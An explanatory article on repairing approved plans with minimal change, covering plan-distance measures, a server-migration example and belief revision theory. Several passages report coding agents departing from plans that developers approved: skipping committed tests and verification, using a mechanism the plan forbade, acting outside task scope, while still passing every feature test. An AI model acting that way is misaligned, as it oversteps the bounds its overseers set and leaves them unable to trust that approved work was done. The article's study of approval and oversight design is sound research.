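# Repairing an approved plan with as few changes as possible

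## Plans, failures and what an approval covers

Plan repair means fixing a plan that has stopped working by changing some of its steps and keeping the rest. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to work out courses of action, have studied failing plans since the early 1970s. The same problem comes up on factory floors, in the control of planetary rovers and in software that acts for its users. Repair raises a question of authority when someone examined and approved the plan before it began, because the plan that runs after the repair is slightly different from the one the approver permitted. If the executor, the person or system that carries out the plan, may fix a failed plan only by small changes, does the approval still cover the repaired plan?

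Whether an approval still covers a plan after a small repair depends on how one measures "small" and on what the approver was counting on. Most people would probably guess that it does, because a plan with one step swapped looks like the same plan and the approver would find little in it to reread.

### The parts of a plan

Automated planning describes the world as a collection of facts. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, for instance that a service runs on server A and that the tape drive works. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. If s is the state before an action a, Add(a) the facts that a makes true and Del(a) the facts that it makes false, then the state afterwards is

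s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

An action removes the facts it deletes, then adds its new ones, and leaves all other facts unchanged. A goal is a condition on the final state. A plan is a sequence of actions that should lead from the starting state to the goal. It works if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds after the last action. Some plans leave part of the sequence open, so that two steps that don't affect each other can run in either order.

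The goal constrains only where the plan ends, and preconditions constrain only what is possible along the way. A planner (a planning program) given only these will treat a careful plan and a reckless one as equally good if both reach the goal. Attaching costs to actions or adding conditions to the goal can give the planner more guidance, but somebody has to think of them and write them down.

### Repair and replanning

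Plans fail, broadly, either because the world differs from what the planner expected or because the goal changes, according to Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) in *Plan stability*. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) describes a common case of the first kind, in which an outside event or another agent's action undoes a precondition of a later step. Any such change in the world, the resources or the goal is a disturbance.

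After a disturbance, the executor can replan, which means searching for a plan from the current state without using the old one, or repair, which means modifying the old plan. *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning* (van der Krogt and de Weerdt, 2005) reduces repair to two operations, removing actions and adding them. In its example, a flat tyre disrupts a plan to drive to a meeting. One repair adds the steps for fitting the spare and then drives as before. If the meeting is too important to be late for, a better repair removes the drive and adds a taxi ride.

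There is no sharp boundary between repair and replanning. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt's method removes small groups of actions and tries to complete what remains, then removes larger groups if that fails. In the worst case, it discards the whole plan and plans from scratch. Repair also doesn't guarantee a similar plan. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* defines repair as solving one planning problem with the help of a plan that solved a similar one, which puts no limit on how different the new plan may be. A planner working from scratch can also happen to produce a plan close to the original. An approver who is told that the executor only repaired the plan should therefore not assume that it changed very little.

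Van der Krogt and de Weerdt give two reasons to stay close to the original plan. It may already have led to bookings and promises to others, and they suggest that users may accept a familiar-looking plan more readily than one that looks entirely new. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, separate these motives. (They use "replanning" for the whole family, repair included.) An executor can ignore the old plan. It can keep the new plan similar to the old one, to save the work of verifying it again, explaining it to a supervisor or telling others what has changed. Or it can honour the commitments that other parties made because of the old plan. In extreme cases, keeping the plan similar also preserves these commitments. But Talamadupula and colleagues point out that a commitment usually concerns a fact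 about the world, such as a parcel being at the dock by noon, and a new plan can meet it with entirely different actions.

The executor can also stop. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), an AI agent finds that an airline has cancelled a flight the agent booked, or that a web service it relied on now rejects its requests. The agent can keep the parts of its plan that still work, start again, or give up the goal and hand the matter to someone else.

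### Separating the planner from the executor

Some proposals for using powerful AI safely deliberately divide these jobs. In 2023 Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, described an "open agency" model in which generative models propose many plans, independent critics help to select one, and other agents carry it out in increments, within schedules and budgets, while monitors guide any revision. A single model could fill several of these roles, but the design rules out one opaque process that thinks up a plan, judges it and acts on it. *Role Architectures*, Drexler's follow-up, confines each AI system to a role with designated inputs and a designated range of actions. An executor that is free to fix plans undoes part of this separation, because it plans again after the critics have finished and then runs a plan that no critic has seen. But if it can't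 fix plans, it has to halt whenever a tape drive breaks. Allowing only small fixes seems to avoid both problems, provided that small fixes preserve whatever the critics approved.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, already work with a rough version of this arrangement. Several have a "plan mode" in which the agent reads the existing code and drafts a plan, the developer accepts it or asks for changes, and the agent then does the work. The same model usually plans and executes, and the accepted plan only loosely constrains its work. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 attempts by coding agents to fix reported bugs in *From Plan to Action*. The standard plan was to find the fault, reproduce it, patch it and validate the patch; the researchers also ran the agents with altered versions of this plan and with no plan. When agents had a plan, it was included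 in their instructions as advice, and nothing enforced it. Under the standard plan, agents skipped phases, took them out of order and added their own; the one running on GPT-5 mini usually didn't reproduce the bug. Newer models have since overtaken all four tested, and no human had reviewed the plan for the particular bug, so the study is better evidence of how loosely agents can follow a plan than of how often today's agents depart from one.

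*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) studied a situation closer to an approver's. Sixteen developers each reviewed and accepted two plans for new features in a bookmark manager, one in an ordinary plan mode and one in the researchers' own review tool. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without supervision. The researchers tracked 51 commitments that the developers themselves had put into the plans. The agents kept 42 and missed nine, six of which were commitments to run tests, do a final verification or deliver the work in increments. Yet all 32 implementations, including one that left out the planned web and mobile changes, passed every test of the requested features, so the tests showed no failure to meet the goal.

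No disturbance forced these departures, so they were not repairs. But they show how much freedom an agent has in practice when it carries out a plan, and some of that freedom is intentional. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, describes an agent that should fill in unstated details itself while carefully controlling its side effects.

Users nonetheless see it as a breach when an agent departs from a plan they agreed to. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,623 accounts of agents failing their users from Reddit posts. In 763 of them (11.5%), the agent had left the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, and in another 7.5% it had acted outside the scope of the task. Only 35 accounts (about 0.5%) described an agent that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. These figures are shares of complaints, and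 they may reflect which failures annoy people enough to post about them. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, the answers bore no relation to the frequencies on Reddit.

### What an approver may have relied on

According to Felder and colleagues, someone who accepts a plan permits a bounded proposal but doesn't certify that the plan is right or predict what the executor will produce. The bounds are harder to determine, because the approver may have relied on several quite different things.

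An approval covers the plan's goal, and some approvers care only about that. Others care about particular steps. One developer in the Waypoint study wanted the finished work compared with every requirement in the original request. The accepted plan ended with that comparison, but the agent never made it. Approvers can also care about the order of the steps, even when the preconditions allow a different order. For example, a manager may insist that a small group of customers gets a new product first, even though the company could release it to everyone at once.

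An approval also covers the resources a plan uses and its side effects. An approver who accepts a plan that takes a thousand dollars and one night's work has not accepted the same result at ten times the price. Another of the Waypoint developers did not want an agent to alter 83 separate places in the code, so the accepted plan introduced a shared component for all those places to use. The agent built the component, connected it to one place and edited the others individually, across 34 files. The feature worked, but the developer did not get a code base that would be easy to change next time, which was the reason for the shared component.

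A limit forbids one way of doing something and leaves the others open. One accepted plan explicitly ruled out a mechanism for sorting a list, and the agent used that mechanism. A limit like this is at least written in the plan, so an executor can check it when looking for a repair.

Many of the things an approver relies on are not written down. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners before building their tool, and one said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". Another recalled a plan that depended on a connection the company's network did not allow, a restriction recorded deep in another team's documentation. Five of the ten had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or expected to inspect the result. If an approver is relying on being able to undo the work, a repair that added one irreversible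 step would remove that option, even if it contradicted nothing in the plan.

An approved property is any feature of the plan that the approval depended on, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Felder and colleagues recommend that tools for approving plans display a plan's scope, assumptions and evidence, and require fresh approval when these terms change, however small the edit that changes them. This rule is sensible for stated terms but cannot help with unstated ones.

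### A server move

The rest of the discussion uses one small example. A company wants to move a service from an old server, A, to a new one, B, and then wipe A. The goal is that the service runs on B and A is erased. The approved plan has six steps.

| Step | What it needs | What it brings about |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up A to tape | Data on A, a working tape drive | A copy on tape |
| 2. Check the tape | A copy on tape | A checked tape |
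| 3. Copy A to B | Data on A | A copy on B |
| 4. Check B | A copy on B | A checked B |
| 5. Switch the service to B | A checked B | The service runs on B |
| 6. Erase A | The service runs on B | A is erased |

The engineer approved the plan because two checked copies of the data, one on tape and one on B, exist when A is erased. That reason is not in the planner's description of the task. A tape copy is not part of the goal, and the only precondition for erasing A is that the service runs on B.

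The tape drive fails before step 1 begins. Step 1 has lost a precondition, and step 2 has no tape to check. Steps 3 to 6 can go ahead as planned. The executor considers two repairs.

- R1 drops steps 1 and 2. The executor copies A to B, checks B, switches the service to B and erases A.
- R2 replaces the tape with a disk. The executor backs up A to the disk, checks the disk, and then carries out steps 3 to 6 as approved.

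R1 and R2 are both working plans in the planner's sense. In each, every step's requirements are met when it runs, and the plan ends with A erased and the service running on B.

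## How the distance between two plans is measured

A rule that limits an executor to small changes requires a numerical measure of each change's size. Researchers have proposed several measures, and which of the two server repairs is smaller can depend on the one used.

### Counting the actions that change

Most work on plan distance starts from the measure that Fox and colleagues introduced along with the term "plan stability". It counts the actions of the old plan that are missing from the new one, and adds the actions of the new plan that are missing from the old one. If π is the old plan and π′ the new one, the distance is

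D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

where π \ π′ is what remains of π after one crosses off every action that also occurs in π′. Repetitions count: if the old plan contains an action three times and the new plan contains it once, two remain. The order of the actions doesn't count.

Suppose a robot on a grid starts at column 4, row 0, and has to reach a key at column 0, row 3. Its plan has seven moves: one left, two up, three left and one up. After the first move, the robot meets a wall that was not on its map and can't go up. One repair continues left along the bottom row and then goes up column 0. Only its last move is in the original plan, so it has five new moves and lacks six old ones, a distance of 11. Another repair goes back to the starting square, up two squares and left one, then follows the original route for the last four moves. It has four new moves and lacks three old ones, so its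 distance is 7.

The closer repair is the longer one. It has eight moves, while the other has six, and it begins by undoing the first move of the original plan, which the robot has just made. Both distances count that first move even though it is already in the past. Without it, the distance would be 6 for the longer repair and 10 for the shorter one.

In the server example, R1 drops the tape backup and the tape check and adds nothing, so its distance from the approved plan is 2. R2 drops the same two steps and adds a disk backup and a disk check, so its distance is 4. An executor that minimizes this distance will choose R1 and erase A when only one other copy of the data exists. The engineer may also set a distance budget, which is the largest distance allowed without asking again. A budget of 3 has the same effect because it permits R1 and forbids R2.

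Giving some actions more weight than others can't bring R2 closer than R1 unless some weights are negative, because R2 makes every change that R1 makes and two more. For example, if the engineer counts each lost tape step as w and any other change as 1, R1 is at distance 2w and R2 is at 2w + 2.

Any reordering of the six approved steps is at distance 0. Most reorderings would fail, since the executor can't check B before copying anything to it, but some would run. If the tape drive had worked, the executor could have moved the tape check to the end, after erasing A. Every step could still run, because checking the tape requires only a copy on tape. This "late-check" plan is at distance 0, but it defeats the engineer's purpose, because A would already be gone if the tape turned out to be unreadable.

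### Order and causes

Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, object that the outcome can change drastically depending on when an executor performs an action. Their plan difference uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of actions that occurs in both plans in the same order, even if other actions come between them. (Programmers use the same method to compare two versions of a file.) Every action outside this list counts as missing or extra, and the total number of such actions is divided by the combined length of the two plans to give a difference between 0 and 1. If the old plan is A B C D and the new one is Y A C Z, the longest common subsequence is A C. Two actions are missing and two are extra, so the difference is 4/8, or 0.5. The plans A B and B A also differ by 0.5, whereas the action count gives 0 because it ignores order.

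Before the division, the distance is 2 for R1, 4 for R2 and 2 for the late-check plan. These are edit distances, which count the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. Here the only edits are insertion and deletion, but another common version also allows replacement. With replacement, all three plans are at distance 2, because R2 replaces two tape steps with disk steps. R1 is therefore closer than R2 only if replacing a step counts as two edits instead of one.

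Measures of this kind also count harmless changes of order. Copying A to B before making the tape backup affects nothing the engineer cares about, but it puts the plan at distance 2. In *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues suggest comparing causal links to take account of why the order matters. A causal link records that one action makes a fact true and that a later action needs this fact. The distance is the number of links that occur in only one of the two plans.

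The approved plan has four causal links between its steps. The tape backup supplies the copy that the tape check needs, copying to B supplies the copy that the check of B needs, the check of B permits the switch, and the switch permits the erasure. R1 loses one of these links, so its distance is 1. R2 loses the same link and gains one between the disk steps, so its distance is 2. The late-check plan keeps all four, so its distance is 0. No link runs from the tape check to the erasure, because erasing A doesn't require a checked tape. Causal links include only the dependencies in the task description, which left out the engineer's reason for wanting the tape checked first.

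### States along the way and at the end

Two plans can also be close in what they do to the world. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) defines a distance that compares the state after the first step of one plan with the state after the first step of the other, then the states after the second steps, and so on. Two states s and s′ differ by the share of facts that hold in only one of them, out of all the facts that hold in either:

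Δ(s, s′) = 1 − |s ∩ s′| / |s ∪ s′|

If the longer plan has k steps and the shorter one k′, the distance between the plans is

δ = (1/k) × [Δ(s₁, s′₁) + … + Δ(sₖ′, s′ₖ′) + (k − k′)]

so each step that the shorter plan lacks counts as a complete difference. In one of the paper's examples, two plans have no action in common, which is the greatest possible difference in actions, but their state distance is only 13/18, about 0.72. If one assumes that the world simply stays in the shorter plan's final state, it falls to 0.5.

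In the server example, suppose the facts are that A holds data, plus whatever the steps bring about. R2's distance is then 0.62 and R1's is 0.81, so R2 is the closer repair. R1 scores worse mostly because it starts copying to B two steps earlier than the approved plan does, so the formula compares states that are two steps out of line. The result has little to do with the backup. If the executor waited two steps before carrying out R1, R1's distance would drop to 0.46 and it would be closer again.

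Comparing only the final states avoids the problem of timing. Patrón and Birch combine this comparison with their order-sensitive plan difference in a score they call plan proximity:

PP = 1 − α × (plan difference) − (1 − α) × (state difference)

The state difference is the number of facts that differ between the two final states, divided by the number of facts in the whole model. The balance factor α lies between 0 and 1; Patrón and Birch suggest 0.5 unless the setting calls for something else. Identical plans score 1. One drawback is that the state difference shrinks as the model grows. When α is 0.5, ten changed facts out of a thousand lower the score by only 0.005. In the server example, the ranking is the same for any α. R1 is closer than R2 to the approved plan in its sequence of steps, and its final state differs from the approved one in two facts, compared with four for R2. The late-check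 plan ends in exactly the approved state and scores higher than either.

*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) defines a related measure that doesn't require an old plan. A plan's disruption is the number of facts that differ between the starting state and the final state. In the paper's example, a truck and a green package start at C and a blue package starts at B. The green package has to go to A and the blue one to C. The truck can fetch the blue package first and then take the green one to A, or it can deliver the green package first and then bring the blue one to C. Both plans have the same number of actions. The first leaves the truck and both packages in new places, which makes six changes, because three old positions no longer hold and three new ones do. The second returns the truck to C, so it makes only four. If C is the depot, the second plan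 is probably better.

Minimizing disruption is a way to avoid side effects that the goal doesn't mention, such as a backup. With the same facts as before, R1 has a disruption of 5, while R2 and the approved plan each have a disruption of 7.

The choice of measure also affects whether a planner can find a plan in reasonable time. Pozanco and colleagues gave a planner 1,847 benchmark tasks and half an hour for each. It solved 948 when minimizing only the cost of the actions, but 123 when minimizing cost and exact disruption together, with equal weight on each change and each unit of cost. It solved 893 with an approximation that is easier to compute, which penalizes each action for the starting facts it alters, but this also counts changes that the plan later undoes. In most tasks the lowest-cost plan was no more disruptive than the alternatives. In one satellite task, however, accepting a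 cost of 12 instead of 9 reduced the number of changed facts from eight to three.

### Resources that others count on

Other people or agents may have made plans around the executor's plan. Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023), in *Plan Commitment*, therefore measure how far a repair keeps using the trucks, drivers and other objects that the original plan used. Each action in the new plan is matched with the most similar action in the old one. Two actions get a point for each object they share, half a point for an object replaced by another of the same type, and a point if they are the same kind of action. Dividing by the number of distinct objects and action names in the pair, and subtracting the result from 1, gives the distance δ between them. The plan's commitment distance is the average over its actions:

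c(π′, π) = (1/|π′|) × Σ δ(a′, π)

In their example, a truck breaks down before a five-step delivery. Every step names the truck, so using another truck changes all five steps and gives an action-count distance of 10. Changing the driver as well still gives 10, but it raises the commitment distance from 0.270 to 0.457. The loading step shows how the commitment distance is calculated. If only the truck changes, the old and new loading steps have the same action, package, driver and place, and their trucks are of the same type. These matches score 4.5 out of 6 points, so the distance between the two steps is 0.25.

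A second example shows why the choice of distance measure might matter. One agent plans to drive a van to a city, where another agent will pick it up for a delivery to a village that trucks can't reach. The first agent's driver drops out, and the van is in a nearby village. Using a truck that is already on the spot gives a repair at action-count distance 10, while sending a new driver to fetch the van gives one at distance 14. The truck repair is closer by this measure, but it strands the second agent, which loses 368 time units. The commitment distance reverses the order, putting the van repair at 0.40 and the truck repair at 0.57.

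Babli and colleagues then ran 60 simulated trials with two agents, 20 in each of three settings, and recorded how often the first agent could fix its plan without disrupting the second agent's. In the delivery setting, it managed this in 65% of trials with commitment repair, 20% with a planner that tries to preserve the old actions, and 15% with replanning. The figures were 100%, 35% and 35% among robots that share keys and doors, and 40% for all three methods among planetary rovers. Preserving the old actions was therefore hardly better than replanning at protecting the second agent. Commitment repair did make the first agent's plans slower. In the delivery setting, it delayed the first agent by an average of 134 time units and the second by 95, compared with 54 and 746 for action-preserving repair. The researchers designed the settings so that the agents would get in each other's way, and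 each method ran on a different planner, which may explain part of the gap.

The commitment distance also has a flaw. It averages over the actions in the new plan, so dropping an action adds nothing to the distance. R1 consists entirely of approved steps, so its commitment distance is 0. R2's is about 0.15, even if tape and disk count as objects of the same type.

| Measure | R1: no second copy | R2: disk for tape | Late check | What it leaves out |
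|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action count | 2 | 4 | 0 | Order, effects |
| Edits, without replacement | 2 | 4 | 2 | Why order matters |
| Edits, with replacement | 2 | 2 | 2 | How alike the replaced steps are |
| Causal links between steps | 1 | 2 | 0 | Reasons outside the task description |
| Visited states | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.28 | Shifts in timing |
| Facts in the final state | 2 | 4 | 0 | Everything before the end |
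| Commitment distance | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | Dropped steps |

Of the three plans, only R2 keeps two checked copies in existence when A is erased. It is never the closest of the three to the approved plan, and it is closer than R1 only when distance is measured by visited states.

### Whether one measure can stand in for another

An executor might minimize the action count, hoping that this also keeps the other distances low. In *The Metrics Matter!*, Talamadupula and colleagues tested whether it does. They treat replanning as a new planning problem with constraints carried over from the old plan. Their three models differ only in these constraints. Restarting has none, staying similar constrains the form of the new plan, and honouring commitments adds a penalty for each promised fact that the new plan fails to bring about.

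The case for keeping a new plan similar to the old one rests on reverification complexity, the effort of comparing the two plans to make sure that the new one will work. This can include running extra simulations when the planner's model of the world is incomplete. According to an earlier paper by Talamadupula and colleagues, reverifying a planetary rover's plan can require mission controllers on Earth to accept the changed plan and the rover to run mechanical and electrical checks on it.

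The right count depends on who needs to know about the change. Other agents need to know only which actions the executor has dropped, so the count is |π \ π′|. A supervisor also needs an explanation of the added actions, so the full action count applies. R1 and R2 both drop two steps, so they tie on the count of dropped actions.

To compare the three models fairly, Talamadupula and colleagues translated them all into a form that a single planner could solve. For the similarity model, they gave the planner a copy of each action in the old plan, with an added effect that marks the action as having taken place. They made these markers optional goals, with a penalty of 1 for each one missing at the end. The markers for the commitment model recorded that a promised fact had come true, and the restart model needed no markers.

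The test used a simulated warehouse, where forklifts and transports carried packages from shelves to packing stations. Packages fell off at random and vehicles broke down, and a tow truck had to take broken vehicles to a garage. The commitments were facts involving the other agents, such as that a certain forklift holds a certain package or that a package has reached a packer. There were 48 problems, four for each number of packages from one to twelve, and the planner had 90 minutes for each problem.

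Restarting was orders of magnitude faster than either alternative, and the search for similar plans took very long even on small problems. Minimizing the dropped actions produced the plans most similar to the original, measured either by dropped actions or by the full action count. But these plans generally broke the most commitments, even more than plans made from scratch. Talamadupula and colleagues suggest that the few actions a similar plan drops may be the ones that others relied on, and that an action it keeps may no longer have the promised result because the world has changed.

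The experiment used one domain and one planner, gave every commitment the same weight, and counted a promise kept late as kept. It shows that similarity and commitments can conflict, but not how often they do elsewhere. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* found that the structural measures are also less closely related than one might expect. On six delivery problems, plans that had to differ in their visited states differed only about half as much in their actions. Plans that had to differ in their actions differed about twice as much in their causal links. Those plans were meant to be far apart rather than close, so the ratios may not apply to repair.

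### Who should choose the measure

The approver, or whoever will answer for the consequences, should choose the measure when approving the plan. If the executor chose it after something had failed, it could pick whichever measure makes its favoured repair look small. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* divides the work similarly. Software can compute the action count from the two plans, but people have to decide how much weight to give each unit of distance. This is a policy choice because the weight represents the trouble that a change causes them.

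The effort of reviewing a repair may not rise evenly with distance. One possible measure in the same paper has two parts, a fixed amount σ₀ for any change at all and a further σ₁ for each changed action. If reopening the review takes an hour and each changed action adds a minute, a repair with two changes takes 62 minutes to review and one with ten takes 70. An approver who mainly wants to avoid another review then has little reason to prefer the smaller repair.

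The measures also need different information. The action count and the edit distances need only the two plans. Comparing causal links requires the preconditions and effects of every action, and comparing states requires a model good enough to predict what each action will do. A measure based on commitments requires information about what other people are relying on, which somebody has to list in the approach of Talamadupula and colleagues. In an example from their earlier paper, a traveller from Phoenix to Los Angeles has arranged to meet a friend during a stopover in Las Vegas. If a cheaper fare appears, the list has to include the meeting, and perhaps a non-refundable ticket and a deadline. Babli and colleagues instead assume that others rely on the objects in the old plan. That assumption fits a shared van, but it can also lead the executor to keep a van in the plan when nobody is waiting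 for it.

It may be better to measure distance from the plan the approver expected than from the written plan. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) uses the action, causal-link and state distances to compare a robot's plan with the plan a human observer expects. This would suit an approver who skimmed the plan and relied on a general idea of how such jobs go, but it requires a model of what that person expected.

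To use weights, the approver must say which features of the plan matter and how much. Pozanco and colleagues propose, as future work, letting users set a weight for each fact in the starting state or supply example plans from which software could infer the weights. The server engineer would have to put a weight on having a second checked copy, on any medium, when A is erased. But an engineer who can specify that can instead make the second checked copy a precondition of erasing A. R1 and the late-check plan would then no longer work, but R2 still would, whatever its distance.

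## Minimal change in theories of belief

Logicians have studied small repairs to beliefs for about as long as planners have studied small repairs to plans. Someone who learns a fact that contradicts their beliefs has to give up some of them, and can usually choose which. The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1951 that this choice should disturb the system of beliefs as little as possible. The formal theory that followed grew partly out of work on legal codes, where removing one rule can require removing others that imply it. The theory is relevant to plan repair because an executor has to change its beliefs before it can sensibly change its plan, and because logicians have closely studied what "as little as possible" could mean.

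### The AGM postulates

The standard theory, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985 in *On the logic of theory change*. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so K is better understood as what the agent is committed to believing.

If p is new information, the expansion K+p adds p and whatever now follows, and removes nothing. The revision K∗p also adds p, but removes old beliefs where necessary to avoid a contradiction. The postulates are conditions on revision, and the table gives them as they appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), with Cn for "all logical consequences of", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and".

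| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The new beliefs include all their own consequences |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The agent accepts the new information |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | The agent adds nothing beyond what p and the old beliefs imply |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If p contradicts nothing, the agent gives up nothing |
| Consistency | K∗p is consistent if p is | The agent ends up without contradictions |
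| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K∗p = K∗q | The wording of the information makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | K∗(p∧q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q | Learning p and q together adds nothing to learning p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p∧q) | If q fits the beliefs held after learning p, it takes nothing away either |

The theory builds revision from two simpler steps. The agent first gives up ¬p, an operation called contraction and written K÷¬p, and then adds p:

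K∗p = (K÷¬p) + p

The most disputed postulate for contraction is recovery, K ⊆ (K÷p)+p, which is meant to keep losses small. It says that an agent who gives up p and later accepts it again gets every old belief back. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book was a novel, and gives up the belief that she had any children. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. By recovery, the reader should again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel.

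### Entrenchment

The postulates rarely determine which beliefs the agent should give up. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched most readily. A law of nature would normally rank above a single observed fact. If q follows from p, q must be at least as entrenched as p, because an agent can't give up q while keeping p. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. Sentences that the agent doesn't believe rank at the bottom, and only logical truths rank at the top.

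Adam Grove gave an equivalent method that ranks possible situations instead of sentences. The situations that fit the agent's current beliefs come first, and the others are ranked by their distance from these. To revise by p, the agent takes the closest situations in which p is true and believes whatever is true in all of them. A belief is more entrenched the further away the closest situation in which it is false.

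For example, a company backs up its data every night on a tape drive, and a spare drive takes over if the first one fails. In the morning, the engineer ranks four situations, starting with the one she believes:

1. The main drive works and the backup has finished.
2. The main drive has failed and the spare has finished the backup.
3. The main drive works but the backup is still running.
4. The main drive has failed and the backup is unfinished.

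If she learns that the main drive has failed, she moves to situation 2 and still believes that the backup has finished. If she learns instead that the backup is unfinished, she moves to situation 3 and concludes that the main drive is slow.

### New information and a changed world

The engineer was correcting her beliefs about a night that was already over. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon reserve "revision" for cases like this, in which an agent gets new information about an unchanged world. When the world itself changes, they call the operation "update", and they argue that the AGM postulates need drastic modification to describe update.

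An example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difference. An agent knows that exactly one of a book and a magazine is on the floor, and then learns that the book is on the floor. If nothing in the room has changed, the agent concludes that the magazine is not on the floor. But if the message means that someone has just put the book there, the magazine is still wherever it was before. The agent therefore can't tell whether only the book is on the floor or both are.

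Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2014), in *Compositional Belief Update*, set out the two lists of postulates in a common notation, with ψ for the old beliefs and μ for the new information. In revision, if ψ and μ are compatible, the result is simply ψ∧μ. Update has a weaker condition, which leaves ψ alone only if ψ already implies μ. It also has a postulate with no counterpart in revision:

(ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂) ◇ μ is equivalent to (ψ₁ ◇ μ) ∨ (ψ₂ ◇ μ)

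where ∨ means "or" and ◇ is update. The agent changes each possible case separately and then pools the results, as with the book and the magazine. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, treat update as a special case of predicting what an action will do. The prediction has to start from every state the world might be in, because the same action can lead to different places.

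Even the weaker condition is doubtful. Suppose someone knows that a coin shows heads, then hears it being tossed and learns that it shows heads or tails. They already believed that, so the condition requires them to keep believing that it shows heads. According to Delgrande and colleagues, Herzig and Rifi reject this postulate and two others, but keep the one about separate cases. Herzig and Rifi (1999) compared ten update operations in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change* and found only two satisfactory.

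The same sentence can require either revision or update, depending on how the agent learned it. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives the example of an agent who believes that the lights in two rooms are either both on or both off. A camera image shows that the light in room B is on. If nobody has entered either room, the agent should revise its beliefs and conclude that the light in room A is on too. If instead the agent sees a robot enter room B, where movement switches on the light, it should update its beliefs, and the light in room A could be on or off. Bonanno argues that, for any one set of starting beliefs, the two operations are much alike but differ in which situations count as closest. For example, if both lights are off in the starting situation, the closest situation with B on is "both on" for revision and "only B on" for update.

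An executor often doesn't know which case it is in. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* makes the general point that new evidence alone doesn't reveal whether the world has changed. If a tape drive stops responding, it may have broken a minute ago, or it may have been faulty for a month without anyone noticing. Last week's tapes are probably fine if the drive has only just broken, but they are suspect if the fault is a month old. An executor that treats every failure as a new change will trust those tapes either way.

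Including times in beliefs helps distinguish the two cases. Friedman and Halpern point out in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* that revision requires only that the truth of the sentences stay fixed, even if the world changes. "The drive worked last Tuesday" is such a sentence, so the executor can revise its belief about it even though the drive may change.

### Counting changes and comparing sets of changes

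Both revision and update need a way to tell which situations are closest to those that fit the old beliefs. Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, measures distance by the number of facts that differ. His method starts with all the situations that differ in one fact from a situation that fits the old beliefs. If the new information holds in any of these, the method keeps those and stops. Otherwise it allows a second changed fact, then a third, and so on. Each stage requires a consistency check, which is computationally hard in general.

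Winslett's *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (1988) compares the sets of changed facts instead of their sizes. Her method is an update operation, so it treats each possible starting state separately. It discards an outcome only if another outcome changes some of the same facts and no others.

Suppose a, b and c are all true, and the agent learns "not a, or neither b nor c". Five situations fit this information.

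| Situation | Changed facts | Dalal | Winslett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a is false | a | Keeps | Keeps |
| b and c are false | b, c | Discards | Keeps |
| a and b are false | a, b | Discards | Discards |
| a and c are false | a, c | Discards | Discards |
| All three are false | a, b, c | Discards | Discards |

Dalal's method leads the agent to conclude that a is false and that b and c are still true. Winslett's method leads it to conclude only that either a has changed or b and c have both changed. The agent began with one possible state, so handling possible states separately makes no difference here. The results differ only because Dalal's method counts the changes and Winslett's compares sets of changes.

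The choice matters when the facts are about equipment. Dalal notes that if a fault could be explained by the failure of one component or of three different ones, his method reports only the first explanation. If a, b and c mean that three machines are working, his method selects the failure of machine a, even if b and c share a power supply and usually fail together.

The number of changes also depends on the vocabulary. Suppose the agent replaces c with d, which means that b and c are in the same condition. The facts a, b and d can describe the same situations as before. But if b and c both fail, b changes and d doesn't, because the two machines are still in the same condition. Each explanation now changes one fact, so Dalal's method keeps both. Winslett acknowledges that her method also depends on the choice of language, though she doesn't expect this to matter much in practice.

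### Requirements that minimal change may not override

A database's integrity constraints are requirements that its data must meet after every change, such as that no two employees have the same number. Dalal and Winslett both allow protected statements that work in this way. Winslett's definition first excludes every outcome that violates a protected statement, however small the change, and then selects the outcomes with the smallest changes from the rest.

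Whether a statement is protected can change the conclusion. In the update version of the book example, "exactly one of them is on the floor" happened to be true at the start. If the floor has room for only one object, that limit is a constraint, and putting the book there leaves no room for the magazine. The agent then concludes, as in revision, that the magazine is not on the floor.

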